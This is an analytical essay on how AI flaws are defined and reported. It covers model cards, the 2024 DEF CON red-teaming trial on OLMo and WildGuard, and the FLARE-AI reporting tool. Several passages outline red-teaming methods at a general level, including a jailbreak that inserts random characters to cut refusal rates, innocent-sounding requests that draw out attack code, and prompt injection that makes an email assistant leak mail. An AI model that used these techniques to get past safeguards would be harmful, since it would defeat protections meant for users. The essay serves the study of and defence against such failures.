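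With the sample false positive rate of 0.001, a vendor could reasonably reject some reports on statistical grounds. Suppose a company with 500 computers uses the malware detector, which checks 200,000 harmless programs there in a year. At the stated rate, the company should expect about 200 false alarms. If it sends the vendor a list of 150 programs that the detector wrongly blocked, the list does not contradict the card, because the actual rate is 150 divided by 200,000, or 0.00075, which is lower than the stated rate.

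The count will also vary by chance. If the errors are independent, its standard deviation is about 14, so a year with 220 false alarms would be unremarkable. A year with 400 would be about 14 standard deviations above the expected number, which chance could not plausibly explain.

Small tests are easier to misread. A tester who runs 1,000 harmless programs and gets three false alarms measures a rate of 0.003, three times the stated rate. But a model with a true rate of exactly 0.001 would produce three or more false alarms in about 8 percent of such tests. If 1,000 customers each ran the test, about 80 would get a result this bad, and they would be the most likely to file a report. With 30 false alarms in 10,000 programs, the measured rate is again 0.003, but the chance of getting so many from a model that meets its stated rate is less than one in a million. The vendor could fairly reject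 the smaller test for lack of data, but not the larger one.

One such reason would be that the tester chose the programs unfairly. Someone who runs the detector only on 50 harmless programs it is known to block will measure a false positive rate of 100 percent, which does not show the rate in normal use. Because the stated rate applies to each customer, a fair sample would come from the programs that one customer runs. Errors may also come in clusters. If the detector wrongly flags an update to a common office program, it could raise 500 alarms on 500 computers in one morning, and the vendor and the customer could disagree about whether that is one error or 500.

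The exact wording of the card also matters. Suppose the detector's average rate across all customers is 0.0005, but a software company with 300 computers sees a rate of 0.02 because the detector keeps blocking programs the company has just written. This contradicts the rate that the vendor promised to each customer with more than 100 endpoints, but it would not contradict the card if the vendor had stated only an average. The promise would not cover a firm with 40 computers and the same problem.

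Even a precise measure can miss a systematic error. The detector might block every harmless program made with one unusual programming tool. If those programs make up fewer than one in a thousand of the programs a customer runs, the overall error rate could still be below 0.001. The user would then have to argue from the mission statement that a model for telling malicious programs from benign ones should not fail on a whole class of benign ones. Cattell and colleagues would probably agree, since they define a systematic error as a failure to meet the intent "in one or more categories". But the vendor could reply that it had promised only an error rate and had met it.

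### How vendors could define flaws away

Because the vendor writes the standard, it can set one that is easy to meet, or set none at all. McGregor and colleagues wrote in August 2024 that "as defined, LLMs cannot be flawed", because the cards for large language models described the models' properties without stating intent or scope. If a model does a task badly, the vendor can say that it never offered the model for that task. When the essay came out, some of its authors were preparing a live trial of the scheme, for which they had to help write a new kind of card.

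Mistral AI clarified its position on Mistral 7B after criticism. Its announcement, *Mistral 7B* (2023), which Cattell and colleagues cite as the model's card, gives benchmark results and says that people can use the model "without restrictions", but lists no intended uses. Soon after the release, the safety researcher Paul Röttger published a list of 178 prompts and answers, some of them harmful. Mistral AI then added a statement to the announcement that the chat version "does not have any moderation mechanism", according to 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions*. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.1* contains a similar notice.

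Röttger complained mainly that the company had not mentioned safety at all. Under Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, a report of the harmful answers would have failed before the change because the company had made no promise that they contradicted, and after it because they were consistent with the notice.

A vendor can narrow a card in good faith. Cattell and colleagues expect flaw reports to make cards more precise, and users benefit when a vendor admits that a model is unsuitable for some purpose. In the trial, McGregor and colleagues changed the card to rule out legal advice after a participant showed that the model gave it readily and sometimes got it wrong. But a vendor could also narrow the card after receiving a report, then reject the report because the behavior is now out of scope. The panel could prevent this by judging each report against the card as it stood when the user submitted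 the report, as long as someone keeps the old versions.

The proposal has two safeguards relevant to this problem. The first is a "common use" clause for uses that the card does not cover. It is part of what Cattell and colleagues call "dynamic scope expansion" in the final version, and it is mainly for general-purpose models, whose users keep finding new uses for them. If many people use a chatbot for legal research, the vendor should not be able to dismiss their reports just because the card does not cover law.

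The clause works fairly well when the model card doesn't mention a use, but a user may struggle to show that the use is common, because the best evidence is usually in the vendor's records. Even if the panel accepts legal research as a common use, the card will not include an acceptable rate of invented court decisions. The panel would have to choose one itself, and the standard would then no longer come from the vendor's stated intent. It is also doubtful that the clause should apply when a vendor has explicitly warned against using its model for legal research. Applying it would leave warnings with little effect, but exempting those uses would let vendors escape responsibility by adding long lists of exclusions.

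The other safeguard is the panel, which can stop a vendor from misreading its own model card or relying on undisclosed statistics, but cannot hold the vendor to more than it promised in the card. The panel also depends on vendors' cooperation, because the proposal leaves them to implement the process. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that many models have no public card and that existing cards vary greatly, and they call for standards.

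Such standards would probably do more to prevent evasion than either safeguard. If every card had to list the model's main uses, its error rates and the groups covered by the vendor's bias tests, vendors could no longer keep problems from counting as flaws by saying nothing. This would bring back part of the universal definition that the scheme was meant to replace, but it would standardize only what the card must cover, and vendors could still choose how much to promise.

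Vendors also have some reasons to promise more than the minimum. A hospital or bank is unlikely to buy a model if its maker will not say what it is good for. A company that builds a product on a model like Mistral 7B can also publish a card for its own system. If the company promises that its chatbot will not explain how to make bombs, failing to refuse is a flaw in the chatbot, whatever Mistral AI said about the model. This fits Mensch's view that application makers are responsible for safety. But these cards do not help people who use the base model directly, or customers of a company that does not publish one.

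The safeguards should be enough for vendors that take part in good faith, but not for one determined to promise nothing. In his AI Village note, Cattell says the paper does not discuss the scheme's drawbacks, mostly because nobody had tested it. Ghosh has since helped lead work on a broader definition. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts violations of an "explicit or implicit policy" as flaws, so a model can have a flaw even if its vendor has promised nothing.

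Of the four examples, only the biased ranking in B is clearly a flaw under the 2024 definition, because the company presented the model as free of demographic bias. The tester would still need a fair sample of applicants to prove it. The invented court decisions in A are a flaw if legal research is a stated or common use and the model invents cases more often than its vendor's stated error rate. The jailbreak in C is a flaw if the vendor promised the system would refuse such requests, and the wording of that promise determines whether one success in a hundred tries is enough. The email assistant's leak in D is very likely a flaw, since hardly any vendor would intend the assistant to send private mail to strangers. But the vendor could exclude it by listing prompt injection as a known issue, though the leak would still meet the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability.

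## The 2024 DEF CON trial of flaw reports

The definition by Cattell and colleagues had its first trial in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. The AI Village, the part of DEF CON devoted to AI, planned the trial in about three months and named it Generative Red Team 2. At the first Generative Red Team, in 2023, more than 2,000 people had tried to get bad answers out of several companies' models. In 2024 participants wrote reports about a single model, and a panel decided whether each report described a flaw. According to *World's biggest hacker fest spotlights AI's soaring importance* (Goldman, 2024), the organizers also wanted to develop a process for writing and sharing such reports, like the existing one for software vulnerabilities.

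### A model card that invited contradiction

The model was OLMo (Open Language Model), from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. The institute's WildGuard model filtered OLMo's prompts and answers. Staff from the institute and from UL Research Institutes, its partner on safety, acted as the vendor. For two days, they judged reports in the room as they came in. Participants who disagreed with a decision could appeal to independent experts.

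The organizers wrote a new model card for the event to give testers many claims to contradict. They claimed that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model and that WildGuard stopped harmful ones. McGregor and colleagues, several of whom sat on the panel, describe the claims as "intentionally lofty and unachievable". Some claims included numbers. For example, participant Colin Shea-Blymyer quotes a promise to refuse at least 95 percent of toxic questions about members of minority groups in *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a post for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The organizers also left out some statements they thought belonged in the card, so that participants could find the omissions.

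The panel graded each report on significance, evidence and consistency, three criteria from AI Village's *Rubric*. Significance meant that the report showed a violation of the card that called for changing the card or the model. Evidence meant that the tester had collected sound data and drawn a fair statistic from it. Consistency depended on whether a published evaluation already covered the behavior. Ideally, none did. A tester could challenge an existing evaluation, but the panel would then demand stronger proof.

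In AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, the panel reduced this to a simple rule that a report would earn a bounty if it led to a change in the model's documentation. This test is looser than the 2024 definition. A tester could earn a bounty by showing that OLMo's behavior contradicted the model card or that the card omitted something users needed to know. For example, the panel suggested looking for groups that safety tests leave out, possibly including the Māori, and measuring whether the model treated them worse.

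The 495 participants submitted 200 reports, and the panel paid $7,400 of the $10,000 prize pool. DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, a review of findings from the conference, gives a higher total of $7,850, paid to 48 people.

### Single failures and expected errors

The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review, most often because the participant had shown one example of a failure that everyone already knew was possible. Security researchers call such an example a proof of concept, and in ordinary software it is often enough to prove a flaw. With a language model, it shows only that the failure rate is above zero, which the vendor had never denied. Han, Rao and colleagues had warned in *WildGuard* (2024) that their model "will sometimes make incorrect judgments".

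AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* gives the example of a model that behaves properly 99 percent of the time. Someone trying random prompts will need about 100, on average, to find a failure. If each of the 495 participants had tried 100 prompts on such a model, they would have collected about 495 bad answers in total, which is consistent with its stated error rate.

The panel therefore wanted participants to measure a rate. It told one participant to quote the part of the card he disputed and compare the failure rate it gave with the one he observed. If the card gave no rate, he needed figures to show that something was missing. The event's software logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide the runs in which the model behaved well. In spot checks, the panel found several reports whose claims did not match their data.

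A tester also has to choose which prompts the rate covers. Running one prompt 500 times gives a precise failure rate for that prompt but almost no information about any other. By the end of the first day, the panel was asking for at least 20 different prompts on a theme. Deciding how narrow the theme may be is harder. Shea-Blymyer asks whether a card should change if a model refuses only 90 percent of toxic questions about left-handed people. If the model's true refusal rate were 95 percent for every group, someone who asked 20 questions about each of 20 groups could still expect about five groups to show a rate of 90 percent or lower by chance.

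Before calculating any rate, the panel had to decide which answers counted as failures. Sometimes this depended on what the user wanted the information for, which the panel could not know. Laws and customs also differ, so a picture of a religious figure may be illegal in one country and welcome in another. The event's software did not let testers label answers as safe or unsafe, and McGregor and colleagues consider a way to do this the most valuable feature to add. Observers from CSET (2024) also found that deciding what counts as a failure remained deeply subjective, even with software to automate the testing.

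### How the bounties changed

After half a day of judging, the panel raised the bounty tenfold, to $500, for a report that changed the card. It also created a $50 tier for a single prompt that produced a violation, so that newcomers could earn something while they gathered more evidence. The panel then went back through all the reports it had received and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks.

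This created a new problem, because someone with a working jailbreak can apply it to one forbidden request after another. Two hundred such reports at $50 each would have used up the prize pool. At the end of the first day, the panel stopped accepting jailbreaks in the lower tier. A jailbreak could still earn $500, but only if the tester demonstrated a more general failure. The researcher in example C might have earned $50 for a jailbreak on Friday and nothing for the same one on Saturday.

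The organizers used the word "violation" inconsistently. In their notice about the $50 tier, they told participants that a single prompt could produce "model card violations". McGregor and colleagues later wrote that single examples are not violations when the system is probabilistic. This is stricter than the original proposal, in which a single input and output were enough to file a report. McGregor and colleagues now recommend designing the process to find systematic violations, with small and limited rewards for single examples.

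Both tiers depended mainly on how general a failure was. Cattell and colleagues had made an exception for errors so severe that one occurrence justifies a report, but the tiers had no such exception. A vendor that copied the tiers would need a separate rule for very rare but disastrous failures.

The organizers also began to require English, because the judges had trouble grading answers in languages such as Japanese and Korean. The rule made grading manageable, but some real flaws could no longer earn a bounty, since a harmful answer in Korean departs from the model card as much as one in English does.

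### From single jailbreaks to a measured weakness

McGregor and colleagues describe one participant, whom they call the security engineer, as typical of those who came. He began by submitting single jailbreaks and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. The $50 tier encouraged him, but the exclusion of jailbreaks frustrated him again. He eventually earned $2,350, almost a third of what the panel paid out. Farley reports winning the same amount in *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, so he is almost certainly the engineer.

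Farley was used to reporting weaknesses in websites, and he had to ask the panel what a model card was. On the first night he stayed up until 3 a.m. working on one kind of jailbreak. He ran 20 prompts 25 times each and submitted the results, but the panel asked for more data. He added prompts and showed which versions worked well, less well or not at all. After another round of revisions, the panel paid him $500.

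It also added his finding to the card. According to the new entry, inserting random characters into a prompt as noise can lower the refusal rate for malicious requests from a nominal 90 percent to between 66 and 72 percent, which means the share the system fails to refuse can rise from 10 percent to about 30. This is more useful than a list of successful prompts because a developer who reads it knows what kind of input to test and roughly how much worse the system performs.

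His second $500 report showed that the system was more likely to provide attack code when the request sounded innocent. He also won a $1,000 prize for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

Other participants were confused too. In AI Village's *A series of firsts!*, a developer from a UK government department describes spending most of the event on a universal jailbreak. The developer earned a bounty after adding more data, but concluded that it would have been easier to look for ordinary uses in which the model violated its model card.

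### Closing a flaw by changing the card

Shea-Blymyer, whom McGregor and colleagues call the policy researcher, took that approach. He too had started with a jailbreak and earned a bounty for it. After talking to an organizer, he realized he should attack the model card instead of the model. The card implied that OLMo could give advice of any kind, and he remembered the lawyer who had relied on ChatGPT for research.

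He first tried to get the model to agree with common misconceptions about the law. This worked, but he had to read every answer closely to see whether it was wrong. He then asked about laws that did not exist, such as a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation" that supposedly applied to food trucks. The model supplied a bill number and a summary. Any such summary had to be false, so these answers were much easier to grade. He submitted eight prompts with detailed statistics, and the panel asked for 20. He added 12 more and won the prize for the best single report.

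The panel responded by changing the card. McGregor and colleagues say the new version explicitly disclaims legal advice. Shea-Blymyer describes a milder addition, a warning that the model may accidentally give professional advice and is no substitute for a qualified professional. On either account, the model had not changed and would presumably still have summarized the imaginary bill. But the vendor had now disclaimed that use, so the same behavior would no longer be a flaw under the 2024 definition.

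Farley's finding had a similar outcome. Before the change, a refusal rate of 70 percent on noisy prompts was far below the card's 90 percent. Once the panel had published the range of 66 to 72 percent, the same rate was an expected error. Whether a result is a flaw or an expected error therefore depends partly on what the vendor has already admitted. Under the CVE definition, by contrast, a way to steal data from software is still a vulnerability after the vendor documents it.

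Before the event, McGregor and colleagues wrote in *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards* that a flaw may require changing the documentation even if the model stays the same. They do not regard such changes as a loophole. The panel compared them to the suffocation warnings on plastic bags. A warning can be the right response when nobody can make the product safe for a particular use, and a company planning a legal research tool would want to know that OLMo invents laws.

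McGregor and colleagues also argue that the new disclaimer makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the court filings in example A, but they did not measure this. The claim is plausible for companies that read model cards before building a product. However, the lawyers and clients in those cases used finished chatbots and may never have looked at a model card. The warning would probably have to appear in the chatbot itself to reach them.

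The disclaimer corrected an overly broad claim in the card but did not fix the guardrails, which Shea-Blymyer learned were supposed to stop the model from giving legal advice. The institute had already disclaimed legal advice in other documentation that participants did not see. A promise that the system refuses requests for legal advice would have been more demanding for the vendor, because testers could check it, whereas no answer from the model can contradict a warning against relying on its answers.

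The trial's design favored changes to the model card, because the panel paid for them and had no time to retrain a model. McGregor and colleagues expect the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit from the reports. Those versions would be a better test of whether flaw reporting improves models.

### Forbidding uses or permitting them

McGregor and colleagues describe the panel's response as denylisting, in which the vendor permits every use except those it has found unsafe. The alternative is allowlisting, in which the vendor lists the uses it supports and users should assume it supports no others. Companies can learn from an allowlist what the vendor has reason to believe the model can do, though the list doesn't prevent misuse. An allowlist resembles the safety cases for other products, in which engineers present evidence that a system is safe for a specific use in a specific setting.

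The choice between an allowlist and a denylist matters most for uses that nobody has considered. Suppose someone relies on a model to plan a scuba dive, and the plan is dangerous. If the vendor has promised to support all common uses and has only a denylist, the diver can argue that the bad plan is a flaw. If the vendor has an allowlist that doesn't include diving, the diver had fair warning, but the plan is not a flaw. An allowlist therefore informs users better but leaves testers less to report. Shea-Blymyer would have had a much weaker case against a card that listed a few supported uses and left out legal advice.

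Developers of language models mostly do the opposite, advertising their models as general-purpose and disclaiming uses after something goes wrong. McGregor and colleagues think the best solution is probably to use both lists. In their essay before the event, they proposed starting with the uses that are most popular and most likely to cause serious harm. The vendor would gather evidence about each use and add that use to one of the lists, until the lists covered most of what people do with the model.

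They also see reason to forbid a use when the vendor has nobody qualified to judge reports about it. The panel could consult legal experts at DEF CON, but a vendor might have no one who can assess medical answers. They suggest that such a vendor prohibit medical use and train the system to refuse medical questions. This is sensible for a small developer, but a large company could use it as an excuse and avoid complaints about medical answers by not hiring anyone who understands them.

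### The model or the system

Most reports concerned the claims about filtering harmful content, and for many of these it was unclear which component had failed. The panel had expected the system to give a fixed refusal whenever WildGuard detected something harmful. While judging reports, it discovered that the event's software instead sent the request back to OLMo with added instructions to refuse, and OLMo did not always refuse. This made the system easier to jailbreak than the panel had intended.

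When a harmful answer got through, WildGuard might have failed to detect the problem, or it might have detected the problem but OLMo did not follow the second request, which told it to refuse. Better training for WildGuard would help only in the first case. In the second, a fixed refusal would have solved the problem without retraining. Participants could not tell the two cases apart because they saw only the final answer and did not know about the second request.

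This uncertainty does not affect whether the behavior was a flaw, because the card is supposed to cover the whole system, a rule that McGregor and colleagues endorse. But the findings may not apply elsewhere, since the drop in refusals that Farley measured may be partly due to the event's software. A company that combined OLMo and WildGuard with a fixed refusal might see a smaller drop, while one that used OLMo alone might get even fewer refusals. WildGuard's published benchmark scores would not resolve this uncertainty, because they measure how well it classifies text, not what OLMo does next.

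### How far the results apply

The trial showed that people with no experience of testing AI models could produce useful flaw reports within two days, but they had a lot of help. The panel ran what McGregor and colleagues call a help desk, where participants could ask in person what was wrong with their reports. The panel members wanted participants to succeed, and they had helped write a model card that nobody expected the model to match. A company with a product to sell would probably promise less and might fight harder over each report. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how the scheme would work with an unwilling vendor, or how often an appeal panel would have to intervene.

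The trial also involved only one model, from an unusually open developer. The participants were mostly hackers who wanted to get past the guardrails, so their reports were similar and the panel had the expertise to judge them. Job applicants or patients would send different complaints, and a vendor would need other experts to assess them. The trial did not test a waiting period before publication, because AI Village had planned from the start to publish all the data shortly after the event.

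Cattell, who ran the trial and helped devise the scheme, was more critical afterward. In *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security*, he concluded that companies could not handle large numbers of reports against individual model cards by hand. One difficulty is that a report can reveal a problem in the evaluation behind a claim. HarmBench, a set of tests that the organizers had used to support the card, had gaps in its coverage of malicious code and copyright. A report of such a gap may give the vendor reason to change the card and the evaluation but not the model, while another report might lead to changes in the evaluation and the model but not the card.

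Cattell proposed a shared list of uses and restrictions, each with its own tests. Vendors would choose which uses and restrictions to support, and the public could report errors in the tests. For the next event, in 2025, the organizers planned to pay bounties for finding evaluations that were incomplete or wrong. They explained in AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* that in 2024 they had assumed the evaluations behind the model card were accurate, but had found that faulty ones could give false assurance.

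## The 2025 proposal and FLARE-AI: flaws as policy violations

In March 2025, seven months after the DEF CON trial, 34 authors called for a reporting system that would cover more kinds of AI flaws. They included Ghosh, McGregor and people from Google, Microsoft and the bug bounty companies HackerOne and Bugcrowd. Their paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, is about general-purpose AI systems, such as chatbots that people use for many different tasks. Some developers of these systems already ran bug bounties, but often only for security problems. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel urged these developers to consider also accepting reports about safety and trustworthiness.

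Longpre and Appel, who co-wrote the paper, say AI systems were already causing harm by giving bad mental health advice and producing intimate images without the subject's consent. *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), an article about the paper published by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, adds racial bias in medical imaging and false answers. All of these can happen without anyone breaking into a system, so a program that takes only security reports would miss them.

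The 2025 proposal argued that developers could not find enough flaws by themselves. Companies had relied on their own staff and approved contractors, but many flaws appear only once millions of people are using a system. Outside researchers could find more of them but had good reasons to keep quiet. A company's terms of service might forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and such a ban, read broadly, could cover ordinary testing. Researchers who did want to report a flaw often did not know where to send it. According to Stanford HAI, reports tended either to get lost in a developer's email or to appear on social media as a kind of public shaming.

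Telling one developer may not be enough either. Systems with similar designs or training data often share flaws, which Longpre and Appel call "transferable". If a researcher finds a prompt that gets dangerous advice from one chatbot and tells only that chatbot's maker, people can still use it on others. Longpre and Appel therefore proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to every affected company and, for sensitive flaws, set a waiting period before publication. They also wanted developers to pay bounties for flaws and to promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed the rules for testing.

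Researchers would fill in a standard template, naming the system, describing the flaw, explaining how to reproduce it and stating which policies it violates. For problems with a model's output, Longpre and Appel recommended adding figures on how often relevant prompts produce the bad result, much as the DEF CON panel had demanded. The statement about policies replaced the 2024 proposal's requirement that the researcher explain how the behavior contradicted the model card.

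### Policies instead of model cards

Several of the 2025 proposal's authors later built FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI). Anyone can fill in its online form, and the tool turns the answers into a standard report for developers, security agencies and incident databases. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released it on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organizations (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026).

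In the paper on FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as "a set of conditions or behaviors" that makes it possible to violate "an explicit or implicit policy". The policy must concern safety, security or "other undesirable effects" of using the system. They don't define "implicit", but it presumably covers unwritten expectations, such as that a chatbot will not encourage a suicidal user.

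The phrase comes from computer security, where CERT and the CVE Program define a vulnerability in nearly the same words but specify a "security policy". Longpre and colleagues removed the word "security", which extends the definition to almost anything an AI system should not do.

This definition differs from the 2024 test of intent and scope mainly in who sets the standard. The vendor set it in the 2024 test by writing the model card, whereas the FLARE-AI definition allows it to come from anyone who makes a relevant policy. When Longpre and colleagues compared existing reporting forms, they took a "policy violation" to mean a breach of "rules, regulations, or standards", which governments and industry bodies write too. A model can therefore have flaws even if its vendor promises nothing. Under the 2024 test, a report of harmful answers from Mistral AI's chat model would have failed because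 the company had given notice that the model had no moderation. Under the newer definition, the same report could rest on a law against the content or on a general expectation that chatbots won't explain how to make bombs.

Documenting a weakness is also less likely to stop it from counting as a flaw under the FLARE-AI definition. After the DEF CON panel added a warning about legal advice to OLMo's model card, the model's summaries of imaginary laws were no longer flaws under the 2024 definition. They would still be flaws under the FLARE-AI definition if there is an implicit policy that a model should not make up laws.

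The definition is harder to apply to error rates. A model card can state that a malware detector wrongly blocks one harmless program in a thousand, and anything up to that rate is then normal. But policies usually forbid something outright, and a flaw need only "allow" a violation. The jailbreak in example C is therefore a flaw even if it works once in a hundred tries. By the same reasoning, every language model with a policy against toxic output has a flaw, since none refuses perfectly. The definition can't separate an ordinary mistake from a serious weakness unless the policy states an acceptable rate.

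FLARE-AI lets the people who receive reports decide how much a failure's frequency matters. Researchers can optionally describe how common the problem is and attach statistics. How often a model fails then affects how urgently a developer should respond, but not whether the failure counts as a flaw. That is reasonable for a form for collecting reports, but it would be a poor rule for a bounty program, which would have to pay for every bad answer. The DEF CON panel nearly did this before it stopped paying for individual jailbreaks.

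The newer definition covers conditions as well as behavior. Suppose the email assistant in example D can send messages without its user's approval. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected model behavior, so a tester would probably have to show the assistant doing something wrong. Under the FLARE-AI definition, the missing approval step could itself be a flaw, because it lets an outsider violate the policy that private mail stays private.

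### What existing reporting systems accept

Before designing the form, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems for reporting problems with AI. They found that the systems accept very different things:

| What the system accepts | Systems |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities only | Anthropic's form on HackerOne, Google's AI bounty program, OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd, CERT/CC |
| Incidents only | OpenAI's content report form (safety incidents), CISA (security incidents), MITRE ATLAS (all incidents) |
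| Vulnerabilities and hazards | AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) |
| Vulnerabilities, hazards and previously reported incidents | Mozilla's 0DIN |
| Vulnerabilities, hazards and all incidents | AI Incident Database, AIAAIC, OECD |

MITRE ATLAS is a collection of attacks on AI systems, 0DIN is a bug bounty for AI, and AIAAIC is a public list of AI incidents and controversies run by independent researchers. The OECD's entry is a reporting framework that some governments use internally, not a form open to the public. The table's labels are approximate. For example, Longpre and colleagues list MITRE ATLAS as accepting all incidents but also say it focuses on attacks.

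None of the four forms run by AI developers accepts hazards. Someone who found a biased ranking like the one in example B before it affected any applicant would have no suitable form at Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. AVID, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC would take the report but have no process for passing it on to the company concerned. Of the systems open to the public, only 0DIN both accepts hazards and shares reports with others.

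The developers may accept some of these reports by other routes, since the survey covered only the most prominent forms. Google, for instance, sends complaints about prohibited content to separate channels. But testers then have to know in advance how the company classifies the problem. Longpre and colleagues found that a form's scope was often unclear even after a careful reading of its documentation, and that many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's forms.

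Between June and August 2025, 49 experts at 32 organizations gave feedback on early versions of FLARE-AI. Fourteen were academic researchers and nine worked for AI developers. The rest came from incident databases, bounty companies, security coordinators, AI safety groups and policy organizations. Their comments show that the vocabulary was unsettled even among specialists. Security coordinators asked for pop-up definitions of "incident", "flaw", "harm", "hazard" and "vulnerability". They also found it confusing to use the phrase "real-world" to distinguish incidents from potential problems, and preferred to ask whether harm had already occurred. Security researchers noticed that the instructions sometimes used "vulnerability" where the rest of the form used "flaw".

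### Sorting the four examples

FLARE-AI accepts every kind of problem, so users do not have to classify theirs. They start by answering three yes-or-no questions, one of which is whether the problem involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the tool blocks the normal report and directs the user to specialized authorities, because possessing or submitting the evidence may be illegal.

The other two questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. Together, the answers lead to one of four types of report. None of the four examples involves child sexual abuse material, and on the most natural answers each one leads to a different type:

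| Example | Has it caused harm? | Could someone misuse it? | Type of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: invented court decisions | Yes | No | Real-world incident |
| B: biased ranking | No | No | Hazard |
| C: jailbreak | No | Yes | Vulnerability |
| D: email assistant | Yes | Yes | Security incident |

The result for D is the least controversial. An outsider has read someone's private mail, so there is both a victim and an attacker. If a researcher had tried the same trick on a test account, nobody would have been harmed and the report would be about a vulnerability.

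The jailbreak in C also becomes a vulnerability, although it probably isn't one under the CVE definition. The second question is about bad intent and does not mention confidentiality, integrity or availability. The number of "vulnerabilities" reported through FLARE-AI and the number in the CVE catalog aren't directly comparable because they are counts of different things.

How A and B are classified depends on how literally the person takes the word "could". The lawyers in A made an honest mistake, but a dishonest litigant could ask a chatbot for false precedents and blame the software if the judge noticed. An employer who wanted to exclude a group could choose the biased ranking in B and claim that the computer had decided. If people answer yes in such cases, A becomes a security incident and B a vulnerability, even though nobody has attacked either system. Almost any flaw could help somebody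 with bad intent, so it would be clearer to ask whether the harm depends on someone deliberately exploiting the flaw. The answer would then be no for A and B, and yes for C and D.

The question about harm has a different weakness, which is that people may not know the answer. A researcher who discovers a jailbreak can say that they didn't act on the instructions, but they can't say whether someone else found the same jailbreak earlier and acted on them. After the consultation, Longpre and colleagues added an "unknown" option for people who can't identify the model, but the opening questions allow only yes or no. A "no" may therefore mean only that the person hasn't heard of any harm, and whoever receives the report should read it that way.

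### Whose implicit policy counts

Computer security has long had implicit policies, and they cause fairly little trouble. If a stranger can read a company's payroll, nobody needs to find a written policy forbidding it. Companies, customers and researchers nearly all want the same thing, so they can agree on what the policy would have been.

They agree much less often about how a model should behave. Suppose a chatbot gives a frank answer to a teenager's question about drugs. A parent might report that it violated an implicit policy of protecting children. If the developer then makes the chatbot refuse such questions, a public health worker might report that this violates an implicit policy of giving accurate safety information. Both reports would meet the definition, and the developer could not satisfy both. The 2024 proposal resolves this, though not always well, by using the model card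 to determine what the chatbot is for.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that defining a reportable flaw "involves normative choices about acceptable AI behavior" and that others may dispute the views of risk reflected in their categories. They also note that they consulted mainly North American and European organizations. Everyone they listed as consulted was some kind of specialist. The groups consulted did not include patients, job applicants or others affected by AI systems, who may have different expectations, although the authors want everyday users to be able to file reports.

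FLARE-AI also does not include anyone who could settle such a dispute. The 2024 proposal had an appeal panel, even though its disputes would be about a published model card. Disagreements about an unwritten policy would probably be more common and harder to resolve, but under FLARE-AI each organization that receives a report decides for itself what to do with it. If a developer replies that it never had the policy in question, the person reporting cannot appeal. They can still send the report to a public database, which may put some pressure on the developer.

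In practice, people may mostly cite explicit policies. Once a person selects the AI system concerned, the form links to the developer's terms of service and acceptable use policy to help them identify violations. People are more likely to cite these rules than a law or an industry standard they would have to look up, so the developer regains some control over what counts as a flaw.

Those documents also contain both rules about what the system should do and rules about what its users may do, and the definition does not distinguish between them. A sample report in the FLARE-AI paper mixes the two. It describes a researcher who used the normal programming interface for OpenAI's models to work out part of their hidden internal structure. The report cites an "implicit expectation" that such details stay secret, which is a policy about the system. It also says that the attack may violate the terms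 of service on reverse engineering, a rule that only the researcher could have broken.

People consulted by Longpre and colleagues similarly warned that a field labeled "policy violations" seemed to invite people to admit to wrongdoing, so the team renamed it "potential policy violations". The new label is gentler, but the field still covers both what the system did wrong and rules that might affect the researcher. This is awkward because the project grew out of the 2025 proposal, which aimed to protect researchers from those rules. Separate fields would solve the problem, and the one about the researcher could be left out of the copy that goes to the developer.

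### Where the definitions overlap

The paper defines both a hazard and a vulnerability as "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident". The two entries differ only in their notes on usage. Safety engineers commonly say "hazard", while security professionals say "vulnerability" when discussing threats to software.

Hazards and vulnerabilities can reasonably be treated alike. Nancy Leveson, an MIT safety researcher whose work the paper cites for its definition of a vulnerability, gives them a single definition in *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity*. She describes a "hazard/vulnerability" as a system state that will lead to a loss, accidental or deliberate, if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. For example, if a chemical plant's valve can open at the wrong time, the engineers need to fix it whether the likelier cause is a power failure or a saboteur.

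But FLARE-AI does treat hazards and vulnerabilities differently, since their reports contain different questions. The distinction comes entirely from the form's question about bad intent, which is not part of either definition. Anyone who reuses the paper's definitions without its form would lose the distinction. A simple fix would be to define a vulnerability as a hazard that someone can deliberately exploit.

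The definition of an incident creates a further overlap. Longpre and colleagues define it as "a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss, or policy violations", so an event can be an incident even if it hurts nobody. Suppose a developer forbids its chatbot to recommend doses of medicine, but the chatbot recommends a correct dose and the patient recovers. The policy violation alone would make this an incident, but the form would classify it as something else because its opening question is about harm.

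In example C, the researcher has already made the model produce forbidden instructions. This event violated the developer's policy, so it fits the definition of an incident. But the researcher would answer on the form that no harm has occurred, and the form would produce a vulnerability report. Under a strict reading of the definition, nearly every successful test would be an incident, and the incident count would rise whenever researchers did more testing.

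Security specialists are used to this broader meaning. CERT defines an incident as a violation or attempted violation of a security policy. The definition does not mention harm, so a failed break-in counts. That makes sense for security teams, which want to know about attempted attacks. The FLARE-AI paper's definition combines this meaning with the narrower one common in AI policy, while the form follows the narrower one.

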